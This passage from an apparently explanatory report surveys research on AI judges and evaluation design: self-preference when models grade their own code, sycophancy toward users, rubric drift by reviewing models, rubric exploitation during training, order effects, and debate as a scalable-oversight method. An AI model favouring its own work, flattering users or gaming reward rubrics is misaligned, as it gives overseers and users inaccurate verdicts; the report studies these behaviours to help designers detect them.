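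Interference doesn't always make scores more alike, the way the halo effect does. In one published example, joint judging raised an answer's comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered its factuality score from 3 to 2. Separate judging was not always more accurate, either. Measured against GPT-4.1's verdicts on the medical answers, it did slightly better than joint judging for the two larger models tested and worse for the two smaller ones.

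Newer models may be less prone to interference. When Asgari and colleagues put the same check in a shorter or longer list, Sonnet 5.5 changed 2.1% to 3.5% of its answers, about as many as it sometimes changed when it ran the same list again. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges and found that the order of the criteria can also matter.

Separate calls can produce false positives. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li and colleagues had a model look for faults in role-play dialogues that contained up to 20 of them. When it judged all dimensions together, the model found no more than about 15. Judging one dimension at a time removed that limit, but the model then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

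*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly compares language models with Jev, a cheaper model that only returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The language models judged nine sets of work that people had already judged, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev was significantly less accurate than the language models in 4 of 27 comparisons when they judged one criterion at a time, and in 3 of 27 when they judged the whole rubric, so separating the criteria made little difference to how Jev compared.

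For a designer worried about approval, scoring each criterion in a separate call is probably worth the extra money when the criteria include matters of taste, because an overall impression can most easily affect those scores. Separate calls don't replace blinding, because the judge still sees a cue like "I wrote this" in every call if each prompt includes it.

### Self-preference with objective criteria

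Clear criteria make a biased verdict easier to detect. The most direct evidence on whether they also prevent one concerns self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer two sets of tasks and then judge all the answers. The first set had 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. The second had 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to decide whether the code passed each test.

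For each judge, the team considered only criteria that an answer had really failed, and calculated

ratio = share wrongly passed in the judge's own answers ÷ share wrongly passed in unrelated models' answers.

A judge that overlooks 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. On the checkable instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The effect was much clearer on the code tests:

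| Judge | Accuracy on code tests | Ratio for its own code | Ratio for code by related models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks because it made few mistakes overall. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot than a weak model's. To allow for this, the team grouped the code by how accurately all 12 models had judged it. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but zero in the easiest.

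If a model overlooks the same errors when judging as when writing, that could explain these results without favouritism, but the judge's recognition of its own work may also contribute. Among the nine open models, the ratio on code tests was 1.88 when the judge recognised its own code and 0.72 when it did not.

The team also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, some of them subjective. Because there was no ground truth, they compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of five judges from different model families. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overscored its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. The Llama models were stricter with their own answers than with others'. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than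 on those about following instructions. It was also stronger on criteria that deduct points for a fault than on those that award points.

Overall, self-preference was about as strong under rubrics as with single overall scores, and weaker than in pairwise comparison. It was slightly stronger when models judged one criterion at a time than when they judged the whole list. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a model to excuse its own failure. Judging each criterion in a separate call can therefore reduce the halo effect while slightly increasing self-preference.

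Taking the majority verdict of five judges from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.2 to 4.2, but a majority vote doesn't remove errors the judges share. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how three language models had judged 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria. In 96% of cases, they gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

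### User cues and rubric scores

The self-preference results show that a verdict can be biased even when the criterion is clear and checkable. They don't show that a user's hopes would bias it in the same way, because none of these experiments varied what the user had written or wanted to hear. A judge that shares a model's blind spots may still be unaffected by flattery.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds a user cue to a rubric-based judge's prompt and measures how far the score moves. The case for using rubrics to keep user approval from influencing a judgement therefore rests on how rubrics work and on evidence about related biases. The closest of these is anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a judgement towards it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing a judge an earlier score compromises its independence in rubric-based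 scoring, even when that score is unrelated to the answer's quality. A user who mentions that a friend gave her essay nine out of ten supplies a similar number and also hints at what she hopes to hear.

A direct test could grade the paired essays suggested in the previous section with both an overall mark and a rubric that includes checkable and vague criteria. If rubrics work as intended, the cue should change the rubric score less than the overall mark, and most of that change should come from the vague criteria. If scores on the checkable criteria shifted similarly, that would suggest that the user's influence was affecting them through the halo effect.

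### Who writes the rubric

If the user chooses the criteria, a judge can apply each one correctly and still give her the result she wants. The user who wrote the car-free essay could drop the criteria on quotations and objections and add "Uses clear headings" and "Has a varied vocabulary", which she knows her essay meets. Her score would rise from 4 to 10 with every verdict correct. A model that drafts the rubric after reading her opinion of the essay could also pick criteria that favor it, without being asked.

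*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) shows how much a total can depend on the choice of criteria. Three students of Korean language and literature used a 100-point rubric to mark six essays by students and 24 by AI models. The AI essays had higher totals overall, but the student essays had the highest or joint-highest average on some criteria. The study concludes that a higher total reflects what the rubric rewards, not better writing in every respect.

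A criterion's wording may even reveal the likely verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests whether rubric text does this independently of the answer. Asgari and colleagues cite evidence from HealthBench and another benchmark that it does. They also cite an experiment in which edits that kept the criteria intact and passed standard checks still shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%.

A designer can prevent the simplest manipulation by having someone who doesn't know the user's view write the rubric before the submission arrives, then using that rubric for every submission of the same kind. If each task needs its own rubric, the model that writes it should see the assignment but not the submission or the conversation.

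In October 2026, Asgari and colleagues tested having a model review the rubric afterwards for gaps and ambiguities. They found that the model moved the rubric towards its own standards for good work. In their main task, an AI agent inspects a simulated cloud system and reports its security weaknesses. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct.

The hand-written checklists initially passed 97.2% of correct reports. After four rounds of review by Opus 5.5, they passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Opus added requirements outside the task, such as advice on how to fix each weakness. Reviews by Haiku had a similar effect, while Sonnet's reduced the pass rate to 63.9%.

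When a report must pass every check, wrongful failures add up quickly. Ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports will together pass only about 60% of them, if the errors are independent. A weighted sum is less strict, because a report loses only one criterion's points for each unjustified "no".

The drift could also make a rubric more lenient. Opus had revised another set of checklists after seeing 36 reports labelled as correct or flawed. These included a check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. Opus later deleted this check in nearly every case, in one instance because it was "vague". The share of reports caught for an omission nobody had planned for fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other. The check was open-ended, but a reviewer could answer it using a list of the system's contents. Advice to remove vague criteria can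 therefore go wrong if the reviewer mistakes a broad criterion for a vague one.

To find out which checks mattered, Asgari and colleagues divided the credit for failing a flawed report, or the blame for failing a correct one, equally among the checks that had failed it. Of 186 checks that the reviewing models deleted, 78 had been the only check to catch at least one flawed report, and just two had ever helped to fail a correct one.

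A model-written rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports, and testing it on reports the model had written itself didn't reveal the problem. A judge using the rubric agreed with the model's intended verdicts on at least 71 of the 72 test reports in every round, because the model had written them to the same mistaken standard. One revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate for correct reports to more than 80%.

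The drift also occurred on two public datasets where people had judged whether summaries and answers were faithful to their sources. A workable safeguard was to protect checks that came from people or labelled examples, and to accept other changes only if they didn't cause the checklist to fail correct work or miss an error that only one check had caught. This kept nine of ten drifting sets of security checklists within 5 percentage points of their starting quality.

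All the reviewers were Claude models, and none knew what a user hoped to hear, so the experiment shows drift towards the model's standard, not the user's. A reviewer that had read the user's opinion might well move the rubric towards that opinion instead, but this has not been tested.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models on tasks that have no automatic test, such as answering medical questions. A judge checks each answer against the criteria, and the model's reward depends on how many the answer meets. The reward then no longer depends on how much the rater likes the answer overall, but the rubric gives the model a list of specific things to imitate.

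Criteria that combine two demands are an obvious weakness. Suppose a rubric awards three points for "recommends a dose and warns about interactions", and the judge sometimes accepts an answer that only gives the dose. Training can then teach the model to leave out the warning. Asgari and colleagues cite research in which models exploited such criteria by satisfying only part of them, and other research in which model-written rubrics rewarded dishonest answers to unsolvable tasks. Splitting a combined criterion in two stops models from earning full points for half the answer, but makes the rubric longer.

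The *Curse of Knowledge* experiments show how a rubric can mislead a judge even without training. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the weaker answer in each of 1,056 pairs to appeal to a rubric while keeping its meaning. The rubric had helped five of the six judges identify the better answer in the original pairs, but on the altered pairs all six did worse with it than without it, by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points. These losses are small, but they came from a single rewrite by a fairly weak model, whereas training rewards a model for whatever works over many thousands of attempts.

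Rubric drift can add to the problem before training starts. Asgari and colleagues warn that if a model from the same family revises the rubric, the trained model is rewarded for matching that family's preferences as well as for doing the task.

A rubric can also reward agreement without mentioning it. A criterion such as "acknowledges the user's perspective" may favour answers that accept the perspective as well as those that only describe it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote rubrics that each prioritised one of 20 randomly chosen values, such as analytical thoroughness, and point out that sycophancy may be a side effect of overemphasising a value. A developer should therefore measure approval-driven bias with paired prompts before and after rubric training, using a judge that doesn't use the same rubric.

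## Comparing two answers or scoring one at a time

With a rubric, the judge scores one piece of work at a time, which is called single scoring. In pairwise comparison, the judge instead sees two pieces and picks the better one. A judge that has become lenient towards everything will inflate all its single scores, but in a comparison it can still pick only one winner.

### Which bonuses cancel

The usual model of comparison is the formula that developers use to train reward models. If s is the judge's internal score for an answer, then

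P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Suppose this score is the sum of the answer's quality q, a leniency bonus g that the judge gives to everything in the conversation, and a bonus u for the user's own work. If A is the user's essay and B is someone else's, then

s_A − s_B = (q_A + g + u) − (q_B + g) = q_A − q_B + u.

In this example, the user's essay has a quality of 2 and the other essay has a quality of 3. Comparing them cancels the leniency, however large, but leaves the full bonus for the user's own work.

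| What the user writes | User's essay | Other essay | Chance the user's essay wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| "Please be kind" (adds 2 to both) | 4 | 5 | 27% |
| "The essay on cars is mine" (adds 1.5 to one) | 3.5 | 3 | 62% |
| Both | 5.5 | 5 | 62% |

Under single scoring, each of these messages would raise the mark of the user's essay. Comparison removes the effect of the plea, but the claim of authorship still makes the judge likely to pick an essay that would otherwise probably lose. Comparison therefore removes favouritism only if the judge doesn't know which essay is the user's, which requires the neutral labels described in the section on blinding.

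A plea for kindness also no longer cancels out once the judge can link it to one of the two pieces. In *The Memory Trap*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew which poem was the user's, and the remembered plea affected its choices as much as a bonus of about 1.5 for that poem alone.

Authorship labels have a similar effect. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. Thirteen models then chose which passage better matched the intended style. They chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. Swapping moves the human label's bonus from one passage to the other, so the change in log-odds, about 1.4, is twice the bonus, which is therefore about 0.7. The same swap moved human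 participants' choices by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 34.3 for the models. The labels did not concern the user, but the results show that comparing two answers does not remove a bonus that only one of them receives.

The bonuses cancel exactly only if both answers get the same one. A lenient judge might add 3 to a weak essay and only 1 to a strong one, whose score has less room to rise. The weaker essay in the table would then score 5 and the stronger one 4, so the weaker one would probably win.

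Comparing answers also can't show whether they are all good or all bad. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all comparisons and rankings of those answers unchanged. If two proofs are both invalid, one still wins the comparison, and a user who asks whether her essay is ready to submit learns only that it was judged better than another essay.

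### Flattering answers

A judge's preference for a certain style is another one-sided bonus when only one answer has that style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how much this preference affects each format. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and recorded which answer each of four open models preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to keep the factual content the same, including any errors. The table shows how often the rewritten answer then won.

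| Style added to the losing answer | Preference flipped, comparison | Preference flipped, single scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

A separate test used formatting instructions that a program can check, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed every instruction, scoring them one at a time produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. Comparing them produced ties in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties and told the judge to consider only the instructions. When answers that broke one or more instructions were made to sound assertive, comparison became much less accurate at picking the answer that followed them all, especially if the other answer broke only one or two. Single scoring was about as accurate as before.

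The logistic model doesn't explain this gap by itself, because a fixed bonus for style would raise a single score as much as it raises the lead in a comparison. Rounding may explain part of it. Two answers worth 6.1 and 6.3 both score 6 on a whole-number scale, but the second can still win a direct comparison. However, Tripathi and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probability, which should reduce the effect of rounding. They suggest that a side-by-side view amplifies small differences in tone. When two answers are equally good, tone may be the most noticeable difference.

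These results concern a judge's preference for flattering text, which is different from a tendency to side with its user. The flattering answers were exceptionally polite and supportive towards whoever had asked the question, but neither answer was the user's work, and the prompt didn't indicate which one anyone preferred. A judge could prefer warm prose but not be swayed by a user saying "I wrote this", or the reverse. The judges were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. For a user, the most relevant case is comparing her own draft with an assistant's polished rewrite, since the two often differ in tone as well as quality.

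### Close calls

Forced choices are unstable when the answers are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. The answers were close by design and averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten when the judges scored them separately. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the question's most common verdict. The figure exceeded 20% on more than a quarter of the questions, and on one reasoning question GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict appeared in only 44% of its runs.

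Yagubyan calls it a paradox that the judges chose winners when their own scores barely differed. But the logistic model predicts roughly this, since two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. The instability does little harm if the designer repeats the comparison and reports the split, but a user who sees one run may mistake a chance result for a finding. It took 11 runs on average to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time, and on the less stable half of the questions it took 15 runs to match it even 90% of the time.

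Setting the models to give their most probable output cut the average rate of departures to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes verdicts more repeatable but hides how close each decision was. Single scores were noisy too, with random variation between runs making up 44.7% of their variance. Each score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the average gap between the answers.

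A user cue can also change the most verdicts when the two answers are close in quality. In the logistic model, a bonus of 0.4 raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but from 95% to only 97%. A test that uses pairs with an obvious winner can therefore make a judge look more independent than it is.

### The case for comparison

Scoring one answer at a time requires a standard, and judges don't share one, as the models' marks for the Brazilian practice essays showed. Ansari and colleagues relied mainly on ranks in their study of medical answers because half a point from a generous judge doesn't mean the same thing as half a point from a strict one. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, gave its own answers harsh marks. In the formula's terms, its leniency was negative but its bonus for its own work was positive, and the marks alone would have hidden the bonus.

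Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, show that the choice between scoring and comparing can greatly change which papers a model rejects. GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of 232 ICLR submissions spanning the full range of human scores. When it scored papers one at a time, its scores were on average 2.13 points too high on a ten-point scale, and 97% of them fell between 6 and 8. With a pass mark of 6, it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. The researchers also had the model compare pairs of papers and converted the results into ratings with Elo, the chess ranking system. Decisions based on these ratings rejected 66.4% of those low-scoring papers.

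However, the two methods ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with the human scores. Huang and Zhou then tested both methods on all 11,513 scored submissions, setting each method's pass mark so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores did. Both methods agreed poorly with the human decisions, but single scoring now did slightly better than Elo and needed about a quarter as many calls. Comparison had corrected how high the scores were but not the order of the papers, and part of that correction came from stretching the Elo ratings to fill the ten-point scale.

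Moving the pass mark is therefore an easier way to correct leniency that is the same for every submission. It works less well for leniency that a user causes, because a plea for kindness raises the scores in one conversation but not in another. A comparison can cancel this kind of leniency too, if the judge sees both pieces in the same conversation and can't tell which is the user's. Huang and Zhou's papers came without pleas, so the formula implies this advantage but their results don't test it.

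Single scores can also hide differences the judge can detect. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. On 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, its single scores tied 59.8% of the time, compared with 3.9% for direct comparison. The reference labels favoured one answer in 3,662 of the single-score ties. Direct comparison picked a winner in nearly all of these, and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time.

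These results are consistent with those of Tripathi and colleagues. Tripathi's equally compliant answers should have tied, so forcing a choice invited errors, whereas many of Landesberg's pairs contained a real difference that the scores had hidden. But when Landesberg's task was to choose the best of four answers and the study counted the cost, comparing every pair did worse than single scoring, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

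*Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier work in which comparisons were more stable and closer to human judgement than single scores. It also cites evidence that comparisons can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent results of this kind in 10.8% of the cases they checked for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. A set of single scores can't contain a cycle, because it always puts the answers in one order.

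### Order effects and the user

A comparison presents one answer before the other, and many judges favour whichever answer is in a particular position. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, tested how this interacts with a preference for the user. They presented 100 factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, as bets between the user and a friend, and asked the model who had won. The user was right half the time and spoke first half the time, so an unbiased judge would award the user 50% of the bets in either order. The figures below average the published results for users who were right and users who were wrong.

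| Model | Bets awarded to the user, user's claim first | Bets awarded to the user, user's claim last | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.8% | 44.4% | 43.1% |
| Mistral Large | 42.5% | 48.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 54.9% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 50.8% | 61.5% | 56.1% |

All four models favored the user's claim more often when it came last. Gemini looked almost neutral when the user's claim came first, so a test that used only that order would have missed its bias. Ben Natan and Tsur say the bias toward the user and the bias toward the last claim amplify each other, but the same pattern would appear if the two effects simply added together.

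Claude and Mistral awarded users fewer bets than they had won. This bias against the user disappeared when the prompt contained only one answer and the user asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" Ben Natan and Tsur suggest that these models overcompensate when siding with the user would harm somebody else. The format can change the direction of a bias as well as its size. These are older models answering factual questions, and the effects are much smaller than GPT-4.1's shift towards the user in the disputes described in the section on blinding.

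The standard remedy for order effects is to run each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. Suppose a judge adds 2 to the score of whichever essay comes last, and the user has said which essay is hers. In the earlier example, saying so put her essay ahead by 0.5. With the order effect added, it leads by 2.5 when it comes last (a 92% chance of winning) and trails by 1.5 when it comes first (an 18% chance). The two leads average 0.5, or a 62% chance, so swapping removes the order effect. But it leaves the whole authorship bonus in place, because the label moves with the essay. A judge that didn't know whose essay was whose would have given hers a 27% chance.

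Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that averaging the two probabilities doesn't give the same result as removing the order effect from the scores. In this example, averaging gives 55% instead of the 62% from removing the order effect. Averaging makes a preference look weaker than it is, although it doesn't change which answer is ahead.

Many systems receive only the judge's verdicts, not its probabilities. They can accept a verdict when both orders agree and otherwise report a tie, but this rule leaves few usable verdicts if the judge has a strong preference for one position. In tests on summaries reported in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order for 908 pairs, and for 794 of them it chose whichever summary came last both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choice depended on the order for only 142 pairs, and it showed much less preference for either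 position. Swapping stops Haiku's order preference from deciding those 908 cases, but it doesn't reveal which summary is better.

More comparisons can't remove a bonus for authorship either. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* for any feature that always accompanies the same item. If the user's essay always carries her name, a quality of 2 with a bonus of 1.5 predicts the same results as a quality of 3.5 with no bonus. The researchers checked this for wordiness on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no further information about how much of an answer's success came from quality and how much from wordiness.

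A researcher can estimate the effect of order by showing the same two answers in both orders. Xu and colleagues made the effect of wordiness measurable by showing the same content in a short and a wordy version. Paired prompts can do the same for authorship, with one prompt including "this one is mine" and the other leaving it out. The difference between the verdicts measures the bonus an answer gets from the label. An assistant that only needs a fair verdict can run just the unlabelled comparison.

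Single scoring also has order effects, since a judge may favour a score because of its place in the list of options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* addresses this by rearranging the list over several runs so that each score appears equally often in every place. Swapping two items isn't enough when there are five possible scores.

### When to use each format

Comparison works better than single scores when the user needs to know which of two pieces is better, the judge can't tell which one is the user's, and the pieces are similar in tone. Choosing between two anonymous essays for a prize is an example. Comparison is also useful when single scores bunch together but the designer has good reason to expect a real difference. The designer should run each comparison in both orders, allow ties, and repeat close comparisons.

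Single scoring is better when the user needs an absolute judgement, such as whether a proof is valid, or when two answers may well be equally good. It is also safer when one answer is much more polished than the other and the judge shouldn't be assessing polish. Single scoring needs blinding as much as comparison does, because a bonus the judge gives the user's work directly raises its score.

A designer who needs an absolute mark but worries that the judge is too lenient can have it compare the blinded essay with past essays whose marks are known. If the essay usually beats those that earned a 6 and loses to those that earned an 8, it probably deserves about a 7. The leniency cancels out only if the judge actually compares the essays. When Huang and Zhou showed GPT-4o-mini three similar papers with their human scores and then asked for a single score, its marks were 2.51 points too high,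 worse than without the examples. They attribute this mainly to the narrow range of scores among the examples.

Scoring one at a time also takes fewer model calls when there are many pieces to judge. Ten essays need ten scoring calls, but comparing every pair in both orders takes 90. A compromise is to score all ten first, then compare only those whose scores are too close to rank them reliably.

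## Two-sided adversarial review

A user who asks for feedback usually has only one piece of work, so there is nothing to compare it with. In two-sided review, one model must argue for that piece and another must argue against it, whatever the user hopes to hear. A third model then decides.

A developer can build this into training. If the judge accepts the work with probability r, the defender's reward is r and the attacker's is 1 − r. Neither reward includes the user's pride in her draft, so the attacker gains nothing by softening its criticism.

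A user cue can still change r if the judge sees it. In the self-blinding experiment, models favoured the user even though they had read both sides of every dispute. Also, most published experiments only instruct models to argue a side, without rewarding them for winning, so an attacker that favours the draft may make a poor case against it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold.

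### A procedure for reviewing a draft

Suppose a user has written a proposal asking a library's trustees to open the library on Sundays. She tells the assistant she thinks it is ready to send. A full two-sided review would have six steps.

1. A program removes the user cues and numbers the paragraphs. It adds a neutral question, "Is this proposal ready to go to the trustees?", and a standard that somebody wrote in advance.
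2. A coin toss decides which of two models defends the draft and which attacks it. Each works in a fresh context, and neither learns what the user thinks.
3. Both write an opening statement of up to 150 words without seeing the other's. Every point must quote the passage it concerns, and a program checks that the quotation matches the draft.
4. The advocates read each other's openings and write one rebuttal each. A rebuttal must quote the passage in dispute. It may concede a point but may not raise a new one.
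5. A third model, which doesn't know which side the user favours, reads the draft and both cases. It checks each alleged fault against the draft and marks it upheld, rejected or undecided before giving an overall verdict. It does this twice, with the order of the sides swapped.
6. A program copies the verdict and the upheld faults into the reply, and the assistant explains them.

For example, the attacker might quote "visits rose by 12% last year" and point out that a table later in the proposal shows a 12% rise over three years. The defender then has to find a passage that reconciles the two figures or concede, and can't answer by praising the proposal's tone. If the attacker claims that the proposal omits staff costs, it has nothing to quote, but it can name the missing item and the paragraph where it belongs. The defender can rebut this by quoting a passage that gives the costs.

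The coin toss stops a more skilful model from always getting the same side. For an important draft, the system can also run a second review with the roles swapped.

The user's side is harder to hide in a review of submitted work than in a quarrel, because most people who submit work hope it will do well. If the service also reviews work that users want to criticise, such as a competitor's bid, its operator can truthfully tell the judge in the prompt that the user may want the work to do well or badly.

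The user shouldn't argue her own case to the judge. According to *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models were sycophantic two to three times as often when a user argued one side at length as when the user only asked for an opinion. If she has reasons that aren't in the draft, the system can restate them neutrally and pass them to the defender.

### From the 2018 proposal to current experiments

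The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, competing to convince a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In one of their examples, a debate settles a question that the judge couldn't answer alone. A debater claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Her opponent makes her say how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of those figures must be wrong, so he picks it and makes her divide that half again. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, such as 91, and the judge only has to notice that 7 × 13 = 91. In theory, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle a very large class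 of problems this way if both debaters play perfectly. A dispute about a draft can sometimes be narrowed similarly, to whether one sentence matches one table, but a dispute about whether a proposal is persuasive can't be settled this way.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels of the digit. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the lying one had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if it didn't. This difference is one reason to make advocates commit to their case in an opening statement.

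Irving and colleagues didn't want to force debaters to lie, so they let them choose what to argue for, and even agree. Later experiments mostly assigned the sides, which guarantees that one debater argues for the right answer but also requires another to argue for the wrong one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read but the judge hadn't. Over three rounds, each debater argued for one of two answers, and a program marked which quotations came from the story. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

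| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate clearly helped these judges, but they couldn't read the story, so some of the benefit came from the quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including maths, logic and questions about images, using only AI judges. On every task, debate again beat an adviser with a randomly assigned side. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Reviewing a draft is closer to this case, since the judge can read the draft.

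Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its own side. Judges believed the adviser about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge that can already see the work. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and defended its answer, then a critic agreed or disagreed. In three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points.

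The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it made the judge less likely to check answers itself. One judge had checked the answer itself in at least 67% of a sample of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before using one.

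They also found that rebuttals added almost nothing. In the pairings where the critic helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Leaving out the rebuttals would cut the procedure above from six model calls to four. However, the tasks had definite answers, and a defender may need to reply when a criticism of an essay is a matter of interpretation.

### Human judges with prior beliefs

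Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they want to hear. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who start with strong beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each person answered true or false, then heard either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser assigned a random side, and answered again.

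Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser stayed about level, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Readers can also calculate from the published figures how many wrong answers each format corrected and how many right answers it overturned.

| People's general view | Format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 43% | 13% |
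| Mainstream | Single adviser | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 49% | 25% |

Debate corrected no more mistakes than the single adviser did. Its advantage was that it talked far fewer people out of a correct answer.

These data also include the closest published test of how an approval-seeking assistant affects its user. In half of the single-adviser sessions, the adviser argued for what the person already believed, as a sycophantic assistant would. Accuracy in those sessions barely changed, from 60.0% to 61.3%, and people corrected only 17 of their 90 wrong answers (19%). In the debates, where people also heard the opposing case, they corrected about 45%.

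A reliable adviser would have done even better than debate. People were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held for any adviser, one that was right about 70% of the time would match debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would bring people to 79% accuracy. Debate is therefore most useful when the user has reason to doubt a single adviser's accuracy, for example because it tends to agree with her.

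Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern on unfamiliar scientific topics. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 50% with a single adviser. Random guessing after the debate would have produced about half of the debate group's gain, because that group started below 50%.

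### AI judges with planted beliefs

Carro and colleagues then showed the same debates to AI judges whose system prompts gave them a true or false general belief about each topic. A false belief might be that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The two versions of each judge differed only in that belief, much as paired prompts differ only in the user cue, so the gap between their accuracies shows how much the belief influenced the verdict. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published averages.

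| Judge | Accuracy with a true belief, before → after debate | Accuracy with a false belief, before → after debate | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 78 → 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 70 → 94 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% | 93 → 80 points |

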